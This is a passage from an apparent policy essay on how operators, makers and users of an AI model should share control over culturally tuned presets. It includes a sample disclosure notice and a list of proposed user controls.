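| Disputed fact or name | Nobody changes the facts by country; the law may force an omission | See what is missing and why |
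| Value judgment | The user; the operator may describe local views | Choose a point of view, or none |
| Floor | The maker, and operators who want a stricter one | Read it, but not switch it off |

This gives operators less power than OpenAI's rules do, mainly in the row on value judgments. An openly Catholic assistant would still be possible, since its users choose it for its point of view, but a ministry couldn't quietly give that assistant to every parent in the country.

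Suppose that A's national library service runs the assistant. Its notice, which users would see before their first conversation and could reopen from any answer, might read:

> You are using setting A. The national library service chose it and wrote it with reviewers from the north and south of the country. We last revised it in November 2026. The setting affects how the assistant reads dates, what it assumes about manners at work, and which customs it explains when you ask about family. People in A disagree about many of these customs. In our survey, 62% said an adult daughter should wait for her parents' consent before she marries, and 38% said the decision is hers. The setting should not affect facts, medical or safety advice, or the account of who claims the border region. We test this every three months and publish the results, including the failures. A's law bans publishing opinion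 polls in the week before an election. If the assistant leaves out a poll, it will tell you so in that answer. You can turn off any part of this setting, and the assistant will still help you.

The notice names the people responsible and gives the minority's share, so that a father among the 38% doesn't assume that everyone follows the majority's custom. It also doesn't use the word "neutral".

For the last line to be true, users would need several controls:

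- **Separate switches.** The father can keep A's date format and office manners while turning off its family customs. With a single switch, he would have to give up the useful parts to escape the rest.
- **A comparison button.** One tap shows the answer with no setting, or under setting B. Since warnings alone do so little, seeing a different answer to the same question may help more, though nobody has tested this for presets.
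- **The full text.** Users can read the instructions behind the setting, along with earlier versions. If the maker trained the setting into the model, there is no such text, so the operator should publish the guidelines and a sample of the training examples.
- **A choice that lasts.** If the father turns the family customs off, they stay off in his next conversation, and the assistant doesn't turn them back on because he writes in A's language.
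- **A route for complaints.** Reports go to someone outside the team that wrote the setting, and people who don't use the assistant can send them too.
- **A label that travels.** When the father copies advice into a message, the words "based on customs in A" go with it. His daughter can then see whose customs they are, and open the comparison herself.

Some operators will have good reasons to lock part of a preset. A school, for example, can require the model to give hints instead of finished essays, because pupils would otherwise turn the hints off. The school should tell pupils and parents which part it has locked and why. Its reason for locking the teaching method wouldn't justify locking the part about family customs.
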